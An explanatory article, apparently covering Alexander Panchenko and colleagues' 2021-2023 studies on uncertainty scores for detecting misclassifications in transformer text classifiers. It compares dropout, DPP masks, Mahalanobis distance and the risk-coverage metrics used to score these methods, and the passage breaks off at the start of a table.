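# Alexander Panchenko and Colleagues on Detecting Wrong Predictions in Transformer Text Classifiers

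## The problem, the three studies and how an error detector is scored

A text classifier sorts pieces of text into fixed classes, such as toxic and harmless comments. Most recent ones are transformers, neural networks that first learn general patterns of language from a large body of text and then train on labelled examples of one task. They make mistakes, and the label alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a number, the uncertainty score, that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Alexander Panchenko and colleagues published three main studies on producing such scores for transformers and on whether good scores require a lot of computation.

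Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments a day, its classifier labels 9,000 of them correctly, and its moderators have time to read 1,000. If they pick comments at random, they will find about 100 of the 1,000 errors. If they read the 1,000 comments with the highest uncertainty scores, and the scores are perfect, they will find every error. With real scores, they will find somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* that a toxicity classifier can err by removing a legitimate comment or by leaving an abusive one unsanctioned. In selective classification, a classifier answers only when its uncertainty score is low and passes the other cases to a person or another system. This depends on misclassification detection, which means using the scores to separate wrong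 predictions from right ones.

The cheapest score is already inside the classifier. Its last layer, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into one probability per class, and the softmax baseline is one minus the highest of them:

u(x) = 1 − max p(c | x), taken over all classes c.

A comment that the classifier calls toxic with probability 0.97 gets a score of 0.03; at probability 0.55 it gets 0.45. All three papers use this method as a baseline, and the two later ones call it Softmax Response. Its known weakness is that neural networks tend to be overconfident, though this matters less when predictions only need to be ranked. In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) distinguish calibration, which adjusts a model's overall level of confidence, from selective prediction, which depends only on how confident the model is in one example relative to another. A moderation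 queue uses only the order of the predictions, and that order stays the same if the classifier overstates every probability by the same rule.

Deep ensembles are among the methods that need the most computation. Several copies of the same model are trained separately, each new text is run through all of them, and their outputs are averaged or compared. Disagreement among the copies suggests that the answer may be wrong. The group's ensembles had five members, and for the 2022 study each member was trained on a random 90 per cent of the data. Training time, storage and running time all grow in proportion to the number of copies. In 2023 Vazhentsev and colleagues put the overhead at 400 per cent.

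### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as with inputs unlike its training data. A classifier trained only on newspaper comments will be less reliable on gamers' slang, and more training data would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. If annotators cannot agree whether a sarcastic remark is an insult, more training data will not resolve the ambiguity. Such cases are common in moderation, where implicit or ambiguous toxicity can make up more than 90 per cent of the toxic examples in a dataset.

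Out-of-distribution detection, or spotting texts unlike the training data, needs mainly epistemic uncertainty. Error detection is harder. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* that it also needs aleatoric uncertainty, because a classifier can misclassify texts that look familiar but lie near the border between two classes. The 2023 study illustrates this with a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. The softmax baseline's uncertainty score is high in the strip between the crescents and low far away from both, where the classifier has no basis for an answer. A score that measures distance from the training data is high far from the crescents but low in the strip between them.

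The second blind spot also occurs in practice. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) examined CADE, a system that flags Android apps lying far from the centre of every known class. On apps from 2021 to 2024, the errors clustered at short distances, among apps that looked typical. An analyst who reviewed only the distant apps would have missed those errors. The example comes from malware rather than text, but it shows that unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of error.

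### The group and its studies

Panchenko works at Skoltech, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Moscow. His Skoltech staff page, *Aleksander Panchenko*, lists him as full professor and head of the Natural Language Processing Laboratory. He is also affiliated with AIRI, a Russian AI research institute. The 2023 paper gives both affiliations, and an undated author note to Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues' *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* describes him as a leading research scientist at AIRI. With that benchmark, the collaboration moved on to large language models.

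Panchenko is a middle author on all three studies of classifiers: fifth of six in 2021, eighth of twelve in 2022, and fourth of seven in 2023. Artem Shelmanov and Maxim Panov are also on all three, and Artem Vazhentsev is first author of the later two, so the findings belong to the group. They are technical claims about which score finds more errors and how much computation it takes. Panchenko does not set out personal views on AI risk in any of the papers.

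The first study, *How Certain is Your Transformer?* (Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues, 2021), tested scores from random dropout. The 2022 study added scores based on distance to the training data, and the 2023 study combined distance with the classifier's probabilities.

| Study | Models (parameters) | Tasks | Trained models per setting | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelmanov and colleagues, EACL 2021 | ELECTRA (110 million), DistilBERT (66 million) | SST-2, MRPC, CoLA | 3 | ROC AUC |
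| Vazhentsev and colleagues, ACL 2022 | ELECTRA (110 million), DeBERTa (138 million) | MRPC, SST-2, CoLA, CoNLL-2003 | 6 | Risk-coverage area, reversed pair proportion |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues, ACL 2023 | ELECTRA, BERT (110 million each) | Five toxicity datasets, 20 News Groups, SST-5, Amazon reviews | 5 | Risk-coverage area |

In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative. In MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. CoNLL-2003 is a named entity recognition task, in which the model labels each word as part of a name or not. The first three have small test sets. MRPC's has about 400 items, and the model gets fewer than 50 of them wrong at the roughly 88 per cent accuracy the group reports. Every comparison of scores on MRPC depends on where those errors fall in the ranking, which is a good reason to train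 the model several times.

### Scoring an error detector

If we sort five predictions, two of them wrong, from lowest to highest uncertainty, a good uncertainty score puts the errors in places 4 and 5, while a bad one might put them in places 1 and 3.

| | Errors in places 4 and 5 | Errors in places 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 1 | 1/6 |
| Reversed pair proportion | 0 | 5/25 |
| Cumulative errors | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
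| Area, summing the counts | 3 | 8 |
| Error rate among accepted predictions | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5 | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 |
| Area, summing the rates | 0.65 | 3.07 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Two errors and three correct predictions make six pairs. In the bad ordering, only one pair is ranked correctly (the error in place 3 against the correct prediction in place 2), so the ROC AUC is 1/6. A random score gets 1/2 on average. With ELECTRA, Shelmanov and colleagues measured between 78.6 and 79.7 per cent for the softmax baseline on their three tasks, so a score that needs no extra computation already ranks about four pairs in five correctly.

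The reversed pair proportion, which Xin and colleagues introduced, is the number of pairs in the wrong order divided by the square of the number of predictions. Lower values are better. The group reports it multiplied by 100.

The risk-coverage area resembles the moderation queue more closely. Predictions are accepted one at a time, starting with the most certain. Coverage is the share accepted so far, and risk is the error among them. The area adds up the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is again better.

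The group's areas are almost certainly sums of error rates, although the 2022 paper describes the curve as a cumulative sum of loss. Read literally, that description means summing error counts, which gives 3 and 8 in the example. The printed figures cannot be sums of counts. For the softmax baseline on MRPC, the paper reports a reversed pair proportion of 2.58 per cent, or about 4,100 reversed pairs on 400 items. Each reversed pair adds one to a sum of counts (the five in the example raise the area from 3 to 8), so the area would have to exceed 4,100, but the paper gives 22.32. Xin and colleagues use rates, dividing the errors by the number of accepted predictions, and their area for BERT on MRPC is of the same order, at 33.8.

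The area grows with the size of the test set, whether it sums error rates or error counts. Duplicating every prediction in the good ordering gives ten predictions with four errors, all at the end. The sum of rates then rises from 0.65 to 1.13 and the sum of counts from 3 to 10, while ROC AUC stays at 1. The area also grows with the classifier's error rate. With three errors in five predictions, again all at the end, the sum of rates is 1.43, though the ranking is still perfect. A random score has the same expected error rate at every coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in a study of molecule identification, so its sum of rates is about the number of test items times the overall error rate.

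Areas are therefore not comparable across datasets. In the 2023 study, the softmax baseline with ELECTRA has an area of 27 on ParaDetox, a toxicity dataset, and 3,529 on Amazon reviews, but this doesn't mean it is 130 times worse at finding errors in reviews. Dividing by the number of test items can even reverse the order of results from Xin and colleagues. Their BERT model has an area of 33.8 on MRPC and 111.9 on QNLI, a question-answering task with 5,500 test items, but per item, its area on QNLI is about a quarter of its area on MRPC.

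A subtler problem arises when a method changes the training of the classifier, as several in the 2022 study do. Suppose retraining removes one of the two errors in the good ordering and leaves the other in place 4. The sum of rates falls from 0.65 to 0.45, which looks like an improvement, but ROC AUC drops from 1 to 3/4. The sum fell because the classifier makes fewer errors, even though its uncertainty score has become worse at detecting them. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the area measures both classifier accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty score. That is reasonable for choosing a whole system, but it makes it harder to tell which score detects errors best. This could affect comparisons on MRPC, where validation accuracy in the 2022 study ranged from 84.4 to 87.1 per cent across ELECTRA's training variants.

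### Criticism and newer practice

The reversed pair proportion has a related fault. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, compare a classifier that gets six of ten predictions right with one that gets nine right. Each has a confidence score with seven reversed pairs, so both have a proportion of 7/100. But 24 reversals are possible for the weaker classifier and only nine for the stronger one, so the first score is better than chance and the second is worse. They propose dividing the number of reversed pairs by the number of possible reversals and subtracting the result from one. Without ties, this equals the ROC AUC for errors, which the group had used in 2021 and then dropped from its main tables.

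Traub, Bungert and colleagues made the most thorough criticism of the area under the risk-coverage curve in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). They argue that dividing by the number of accepted predictions gives far too much weight to confident errors. In a test set of 400, an error on the most confident prediction adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/400, or about 6.6, to the sum of error rates, while an error in the middle of the ranking adds about 0.7. If the sum used error counts instead of rates, the first error would weigh only twice as much as the second. In one of their image experiments, a dropout score got a better result on the standard area than a rival with higher accuracy and better ranking, because a handful of the rival's 446 errors were confident ones, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Toxicity datasets, whose annotators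 disagree, seem at least as vulnerable to this problem.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all predictions instead, which is the sum of counts on a fixed scale. For a classifier with accuracy a, their metric, AUGRC, splits neatly:

AUGRC = (1 − ROC AUC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

Without ties, the first term is the reversed pair proportion, and the second depends only on accuracy. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six image datasets. The 2022 study partly avoids this problem because it reports the reversed pair proportion beside every area, and the two measures sometimes rank methods differently. On SST-2 with ELECTRA, the group's normalised distance score has a slightly smaller area than a deep ensemble scored by the variance of its probabilities (11.77 against 12.02, well within the spread between runs), but the ensemble has the lower reversed pair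 proportion (0.71 against 0.83). The 2023 study reports only areas for its main results.

Herzog and colleagues measure the quality of a confidence ranking by its excess area, which is the standard area minus the area for a perfect ranking. In their malware tests, the method with the best F1 score, a common measure of how well a classifier detects a class, never had the lowest excess area. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still calls the standard area a popular summary, but averages the rates where the group summed them. The group's later toolkit, LM-Polygraph, also averages them by default, according to *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.risk_cov_curve*. Averaging turns 0.65 and 3.07 into 0.13 and 0.61. The area then no longer grows with the size of the test set, but it still depends on accuracy. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, reports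 ROC AUC, the averaged area and the error rate at four fixed coverages, which seems sensible.

None of these repairs helps when some errors do more harm than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that any metric computed only from the order of right and wrong answers can give the same score to two systems whose mistakes do very different amounts of harm. Forum moderators who consider missing a threat worse than deleting a joke would have to weight the errors themselves.

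The 2022 study also has accuracy-rejection curves, which show the accuracy of the whole system if people correctly label every rejected case. On MRPC, ELECTRA alone gets 88.4 per cent right. Sending a random fifth of the cases to people would raise that to about 90.7 per cent. Sending the fifth with the highest softmax-baseline scores raises it to about 94.7 per cent.

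## Scores from random dropout, 2021 and 2022

Vazhentsev and colleagues raised that last figure for MRPC from about 94.7 to 96.0 per cent by replacing the softmax baseline with Monte Carlo dropout and an extra training penalty. This caught about five more errors among 400 pairs. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input several times with randomly disabled neurons and measures how the outputs vary. The group used 20 runs, so the classifier took about 20 times as long. Much of the group's work in 2021 and 2022 sought to get the benefit while running the large part of the network only once.

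### Three scores from repeated runs

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a layer's neurons to zero at each step, typically 10 per cent in transformers, so that the network cannot rely on any single neuron. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that leaving it on approximates Bayesian inference, in which a prediction averages over many plausible settings of a model's weights.

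To score a text, the program draws a random mask for each dropout layer (a list of the neurons that stay on), runs the text through the network and records the class probabilities. It then repeats this with new masks. Each mask gives a slightly different network, so the passes work like an ensemble that needs only one trained model. Write p_t(c) for the probability of class c on pass t, p̄(c) for its average over T passes, and C for the number of classes. The group computed three scores:

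Sampled maximum probability = 1 − max p̄(c), taken over all classes c.

Probability variance = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σ_t (p_t(c) − p̄(c))².

BALD = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c).

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. H is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose two passes over a comment give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) for toxic and harmless. The average is (0.7, 0.3), so the sampled maximum probability score is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3, and the variance is 0.04. The entropy of the average is 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The two passes have entropies of 0.33 and 0.69, which average 0.51, so BALD is 0.61 − 0.51, or about 0.10. If both passes give (0.7, 0.3), the sampled maximum probability score is still 0.3, but variance and BALD are zero.

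The 2022 paper describes BALD as a measure of total uncertainty and the other two scores as epistemic. Two of these three labels seem wrong. BALD is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters (Fedyanin, Tsymbalov and Panov, *Dropout Strikes Back*, 2020), which researchers normally treat as epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the total is 0.61, and BALD is only the part due to disagreement between passes. The sampled maximum probability comes closer to a total measure, since it stays at 0.3 whether or not the passes disagree. The difference matters for error detection because BALD is zero if every pass gives an ambiguous comment (0.5, 0.5), even though the prediction is a guess.

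### Running the large part once

A transformer classifier has a large body, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, which turns those numbers into class probabilities. ELECTRA's body has 37 dropout layers. If they are all active, the whole body has to run again on every pass. If only the last dropout layer is active, the body runs once and only the final layer, which holds less than 1 per cent of the parameters, runs again on each pass.

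Unfortunately, random masks in a single layer tend to produce similar predictions, because many neurons carry nearly the same information. Fedyanin and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the 2021 study, proposed choosing the masks with a determinantal point process (DPP), a way of drawing random subsets that favours elements unlike one another. The probability of keeping exactly the set S of neurons is

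P(S) = det(C_S) / det(C + I),

where C is now the matrix of correlations between the neurons' outputs on the training data, C_S is the part of it that belongs to the neurons in S, and I is the identity matrix.

For two neurons with correlation r, the chance of keeping both is (1 − r²)/(4 − r²). That is 0.25 when r is 0, the same as if a coin toss decided each, and about 0.06 when r is 0.9. Keeping only the first, keeping only the second and keeping neither are equally likely. In a full layer, the masks therefore tend to keep neurons from different groups of similar ones. Drawing a mask takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, but the program can draw the masks in advance because it uses the same ones for every text. In tests on images, Fedyanin and colleagues found that these masks worked better than ordinary ones in the same layer.

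The masks also leave few neurons on. In the two-neuron case, an average of one neuron stays on when the correlation is 0, and only about 0.75 when it is 0.9. To steady the predictions, Shelmanov and colleagues averaged several DPP masks into one. With ELECTRA, they kept at least 30 per cent of the neurons active on SST-2 and a much larger share on MRPC and CoLA.

### Results and timings in 2021

The group repeated the random passes with five seeds for each trained model. For SST-2 it used only 2 per cent of the training data, about 1,300 sentences, to imitate a task with few labels. The table gives the baseline's ROC AUC in per cent, then the change in points for sampled maximum probability, variance and BALD, in that order. The times are for BALD on the SST-2 development set.

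| Active dropout | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax baseline) | 79.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 3.07 s |
| All layers | +3.2, +4.7, +5.2 | +5.5, +7.2, +7.5 | +3.2, +2.9, +2.8 | 65.5 s |
| Last layer, ordinary masks | −0.1, −1.9, −5.0 | −0.5, −3.0, −5.6 | −0.1, −1.4, −3.9 | 3.17 s |
| Last layer, DPP masks | +3.2, +2.7, +0.7 | 0.0, +1.5, +2.1 | −0.4, −1.1, −2.0 | 3.33 s |

Using dropout in all layers multiplied the running time by 21, but every score beat the baseline on every task. The largest gain was 7.5 points on MRPC, where the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 21.4 to 13.9 per cent.

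Ordinary dropout in the last layer took little compute but did not help detect errors. The sampled maximum probability hardly changed, presumably because all 20 passes start from the same output of the model's body and their average is close to the original probability. Variance and BALD measure only the disagreement between passes, which predicted errors less well here than the plain softmax did.

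DPP masks took about 8 per cent more time than a plain run on SST-2 and 10 per cent more on MRPC. They recovered part of the benefit on those two tasks and none on CoLA. The best score varied by task. Sampled maximum probability gained 3.2 points on SST-2 and nothing on MRPC, while BALD gained 0.7 on SST-2 and 2.1 on MRPC. Someone choosing one score in advance might pick variance, which gained 2.7 points on SST-2 and 1.5 on MRPC, but the standard deviations of those gains are 3.1 and 2.3.

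The smaller DistilBERT benefited less. BALD with dropout in all layers added between 1.1 and 2.4 points, and DPP masks added at most 0.6.

### The 2022 revision and two training penalties

In 2022 the group tried to make the masks even more diverse with a method they called DDPP, for diverse DPP. It draws a pool of 100 DPP masks and keeps 50 for the classification tasks and 20 for entity recognition. One variant applies a second DPP to whole masks, favouring those that switch on different neurons. The other keeps the masks whose predictions vary most on 5,000 film reviews from outside the task.

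DDPP also corrects each mask by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data before the softmax. Temperature scaling cannot change the order of a single two-class model's softmax scores, but using a separate constant for each mask changes how much each mask affects the average, which can change the order of the averaged scores.

Vazhentsev and colleagues combined these scores with two penalties from earlier work. Training with a penalty minimises the usual loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight λ. The penalty does not slow the trained classifier, but adding one to a model already in use means retraining it.

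The confident error regulariser (CER) comes from Xin and colleagues. In each training batch it looks at every pair of one wrong and one correct prediction. If the wrong one has the higher top probability, it adds the square of the difference. A wrong answer at 0.9 beside a correct one at 0.6 costs 0.09, and the reverse costs nothing. This targets exactly the reversed pairs that an error detector needs to avoid. (The formula in the 2022 paper has the labels for right and wrong swapped, so it would punish confidence in correct answers. The accompanying text describes the intended version, so this is probably a misprint.)

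The metric regulariser, which Xuchao Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, works on the numbers just before the final layer. It adds the average squared distance between examples of the same class to the training loss, which pulls them together. It also adds a penalty when the squared distance between examples of different classes is below a margin γ, which pushes them apart.

The next table shows the risk-coverage areas for ELECTRA. For each dropout method, it lists the best result on each task among the available scores and variants. Selecting the best after seeing the results makes those methods look better than they are. In the last column, a sentence from the entity recognition task counts as an error if any of its words is mislabeled.

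| Method | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 22.32 | 17.93 | 49.48 | 18.81 |
| DPP masks as in 2021 | 21.83 | 18.19 | 51.06 | 16.23 |
| DDPP | 21.79 | 16.08 | 47.86 | 16.75 |
| Softmax baseline with CER | 14.62 | 14.56 | 56.97 | 21.31 |
| DDPP with CER | 14.34 | 13.56 | 54.01 | 19.44 |
| Softmax baseline with metric regulariser | 18.39 | 16.90 | 44.54 | 20.32 |
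| DDPP with metric regulariser | 18.45 | 15.48 | 43.61 | 18.36 |
| Dropout in all layers, no penalty | 13.97 | 12.90 | 42.95 | 15.79 |

The group concludes that DDPP with regularisation substantially narrows the gap between the baseline and the expensive methods. On MRPC, about 96 per cent of the improvement comes from the regularisation penalty, CER. The area falls from 22.32 for the plain softmax baseline to 14.34 for DDPP with CER, but the baseline with CER reaches 14.62, and the same DDPP variant and score without CER has an area of 22.31. The remaining difference of 0.28 is far smaller than the spread between runs. Accuracy does not explain the effect, since validation accuracy was 86.7 per cent without CER and 87.1 per cent with it.

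The softmax baseline with CER also comes within 0.65 of 20 full passes without CER, so on this task changing the training helps nearly as much as a twentyfold increase in running time. The baseline's average without CER is unreliable, though, because its area has a standard deviation of 8.08 over six runs, compared with 1.62 with CER. CER may help on MRPC partly by preventing a few bad runs.

DDPP helps more on other datasets. On SST-2 it lowers the area from 17.93 to 16.08 without a penalty, and by a further 1.0 when added to CER, but only in the variant that applies the DPP twice. The variant that uses film reviews did worse than the baseline with all three scores, even though film reviews are close to the subject of the task. For entity recognition, DDPP lowers the area from 18.81 to 16.75, with no added benefit from the second selection. That is about two thirds of the improvement from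 dropout in all layers, but the simpler masks of 2021 do slightly better at 16.23.

CER is not a safe default either, because it made the softmax baseline worse on CoLA and on entity recognition. The metric regulariser helped on CoLA but hurt on entity recognition.

With DeBERTa, the other transformer in the study, DDPP instead contributes more than the CER penalty on MRPC. The baseline has an area of 19.42, which falls to 17.54 with CER alone and to 14.80 with both, although the figure for CER alone has a standard deviation of 5.60. On SST-2, adding DDPP to CER made almost no difference (16.57 against 16.50). The datasets on which DDPP is useful differ between the two models, so it is hard to recommend for a new task without testing it first.

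### Later tests of dropout scores

Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) tested the faster form of dropout on five datasets in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*. They reused the output of the earlier layers and ran only the last part of the network 50 times. Dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but the plain softmax was competitive, sometimes better, and about ten times faster. This slowdown from dropout is much larger than the one the group measured in 2021. Reusing the output of the earlier layers saves the most time when those layers take up nearly all of the running time, and one of the two classifiers Holm, Wright and Augenstein tested was a small convolutional network without a transformer.

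Dropout in all layers has also looked weaker in newer work on text. Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) ran BERT ten times per text for *UAT-LITE*. The averaged risk-coverage area worsened from 0.1446 to 0.1478 on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and improved from 0.3186 to 0.3150 on deciding whether a passage answers a question. The change on MNLI may not reflect a worse ranking, because the error rate rose by about the same proportion, from 28.4 to 29.1 per cent. Still, neither result shows gains like those of 2021. Dropout brought the probabilities on MNLI closer to the true accuracy, but temperature scaling did this better with almost no extra computation. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on a software library, likewise found that dropout in a BERT classifier improved only the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

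BALD did best in 2021, but not in every later study. Cádiz-Leyton, Cabrera-Vives and colleagues (2024) computed the same three scores in *Uncertainty estimation for time series classification*, using a transformer that classifies variable stars by their changing brightness. Following the 2021 study, they activated dropout in every layer. Sampled maximum probability had the highest ROC AUC on all three star catalogues; on the one with ten classes it reached 82.2 per cent, against 78.3 for BALD. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) offers an explanation from eye-disease data, where entropy clearly beat mutual information under dropout: entropy includes the ambiguity of the case itself, which mutual information leaves out. In the 2022 results from Panchenko's group, sampled maximum probability was also the best of the three scores on CoLA and entity recognition with dropout in all layers.

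A more basic worry is that dropout makes the predictions less accurate. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) compared 19 transformers with dropout off and on. Ten were less accurate with it on. ELECTRA fell from 73.5 to 67.3 per cent, and a RoBERTa model already specialised in question answering fell from 73.5 to 49.7. Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout is unsuitable for estimating uncertainty in such models, which goes further than their evidence. They measured the accuracy of each pass separately, on 200 test items, whereas Panchenko's group averages its passes. They also did not test whether the variation between passes predicts errors. A moderation system could also take its label from a run with dropout off and use the random passes only for the uncertainty score.

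Dropout scores might also be constant in models that hardly used dropout in training. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) tested this on two generative language models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, by setting the dropout rate to 10 per cent. With only three passes, BALD was above zero for all 500 texts and differed from text to text. The scores were therefore not constant in these two models, but that does not mean they were higher for wrong answers.

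## Scores from distance to the training data, 2022

In the 2022 study, Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested scores that need no random dropout. These scores measure how far a text lies from the training examples, using a single run of the classifier. On sentence classification, the best of them did about as well as deep ensembles and dropout in all layers, with little more computation than a single run. It was much less successful on entity recognition, and its plain form failed almost completely on text written by language models.

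### The Mahalanobis distance

Near the end of the network, the classifier has turned a text into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, which marks a point in a space with many dimensions. After training, a program runs all the training texts through the network once and averages the hidden vectors of each class to find the class centres. It also computes one covariance matrix for all classes, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. The score of a new text with hidden vector h is

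u(x) = min (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), taken over all classes c,

where μ_c is the centre of class c and Σ is the covariance matrix. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance (MD) to the nearest centre, and squaring does not change the order of the predictions.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, with variances 4 and 1 and no correlation, and a class has its centre at the origin. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/1 = 4. The second point is more unusual because the training texts vary less in that direction. If another class has its centre at (6, 0), a text at (3, 0) is halfway between the two classes, yet its score is only 2.25, a weakness that the method in the 2023 study is meant to fix.

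The computation is small. ELECTRA's hidden vectors have 768 numbers, so the covariance matrix has about 590,000 entries, equal to half a per cent of the model's parameter count. A program inverts the matrix once and reuses the inverse for every text.

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis distance score for images in 2018. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues applied it to transformers that classify users' requests by intent. It was much better than the other methods at detecting kinds of requests the classifier had not been trained on. In the 2022 study, Panchenko and colleagues examined whether it could also detect errors on ordinary test texts.

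### Spectral normalisation

The score only makes sense if distances between hidden vectors reflect differences between texts. A network that learns only to separate two classes might place a very odd text beside ordinary ones. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 with SNGP, which replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. To keep distances meaningful, they used spectral normalisation (SN), which divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

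Power iteration uses repeated multiplication to estimate the most a matrix can lengthen a vector. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), then (9, 1), then (27, 1). The direction approaches (1, 0), the direction the matrix stretches most, and the growth in length per step approaches 3. Dividing the matrix by 3 gives one that lengthens no vector. For a general matrix, the procedure alternates between multiplying by the matrix and by its transpose. Vazhentsev and colleagues made this estimate at every training step for a single matrix, the linear layer in the classification head, and measured distances on that layer's output.

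Normalising the matrix after training would not change the score. If every vector shrinks by half, the covariance shrinks to a quarter and all the Mahalanobis distances stay the same, so any benefit must come from what the network learns under the constraint.

The theory behind SN comes from residual networks, in which each block takes an input x and returns x + g(x). If g can stretch distances by a factor of at most 0.5, two inputs one unit apart end up between 0.5 and 1.5 units apart, so the block cannot merge them. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that self-attention, the main component of a transformer, is more complicated and that the guarantee does not hold for it in general. The layer they normalise also lacks the "x +" part. SN limits how far this layer can stretch distances but does not stop it from shrinking some of them to zero, so the case for using SN in transformers rests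 on experimental results.

### Results on sentence classification

The table lists areas under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA and then DeBERTa, and lower is better. "Best training" means the best result from training with no penalty, with CER or with the metric regulariser. The dropout and ensemble rows also use the best available score.

| Method | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 22.32 / 19.42 | 17.93 / 17.83 | 49.48 / 64.05 |
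| Softmax, best training | 14.62 / 17.54 | 14.56 / 15.76 | 44.54 / 64.05 |
| MD | 13.69 / 14.66 | 13.08 / 12.51 | 41.73 / 55.30 |
| MD with SN | 13.44 / 12.40 | 11.77 / 11.10 | 40.07 / 52.49 |
| MD with SN, best training | 12.04 / 12.40 | 11.77 / 10.87 | 37.82 / 49.47 |
| Dropout in all layers, best training | 12.82 / 11.38 | 12.08 / 11.93 | 40.88 / 55.17 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.01 / 14.32 | 12.02 / 10.83 | 43.73 / 58.03 |
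| MSD | 12.70 / 12.79 | 11.17 / 12.90 | 39.21 / 53.43 |

The paper's headline result is a reduction of 46 per cent on MRPC with ELECTRA, from 22.32 for the softmax baseline to 12.04 for MD with SN and the metric regulariser. In that comparison, only the MD model was trained with a penalty. Against the softmax baseline with CER, at 14.62, the reduction is about 18 per cent. The result is still good, slightly better than dropout with CER (12.82) and the ensemble (13.01), though the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. Validation accuracy was lower for this variant than for the baseline (84.5 against 86.7 per cent), so a more accurate classifier does not explain the improvement.

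Most of the improvement comes from the distance itself. Without any penalty or SN, MD lowers the area on MRPC to 13.69, and adding SN lowers it only to 13.44, with standard deviations of about 1.3 for both. On CoLA, SN lowers it from 41.73 to 40.07, with standard deviations of 1.45 and 3.62. Neither difference is strong evidence alone, but SN helped in all six comparisons without a penalty (two models on three datasets). If SN made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 64 times.

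Those comparisons change more than SN, because the group tuned the training settings separately for each variant. On CoLA, it trained ELECTRA without SN for 8 epochs in batches of 4, and with SN for 15 epochs in batches of 32 at three times the learning rate. It also chose settings for MD with SN by their risk-coverage area on held-out data. Some of the small gain may therefore come from tuning. SN can also make the plain softmax score worse. On CoLA, it raised that score's risk-coverage area from 49.48 to 81.25, which makes the score a risky fallback for models trained with SN.

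SNGP, from which the group borrowed SN, did worse than MD on all three datasets with ELECTRA. On CoLA its area was 51.96, slightly worse than the softmax baseline's.

Vazhentsev and colleagues write that MD with SN "substantially" outperforms all the computationally intensive methods on CoLA for both models. This is too strong for ELECTRA. The closest competitor is MSD, which Jianfeng He and colleagues proposed in 2020. It trains on blends of examples, penalises disagreement between two versions of the model, and combines dropout in all layers with the Mahalanobis distance. MSD has an area of 39.21 (lower is better) with a standard deviation of 2.18, against 37.82 with a standard deviation of 2.91 for MD with SN and CER. Without CER, MD with SN gets 40.07, which is worse than MSD. The word "substantially" is easier to defend for DeBERTa, where the area is 49.47 for MD and 53.43 for MSD.

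The other DeBERTa results are mixed, but distance scores still do well. Dropout has the smallest area on MRPC, and the ensemble leads by only 0.04 on SST-2. MD without SN beats the best softmax result on every dataset with both models, which is probably the most useful finding for someone who wants a simple method.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

The group's accuracy-rejection curves for MRPC show what these areas mean in practice. Without review, ELECTRA is 88.4 per cent accurate and makes about 46 errors. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system when a perfect reviewer labels the most uncertain fifth (80 pairs) or two fifths (160 pairs), with the approximate number of remaining errors in brackets.

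| How the cases are chosen | 80 pairs reviewed | 160 pairs reviewed |
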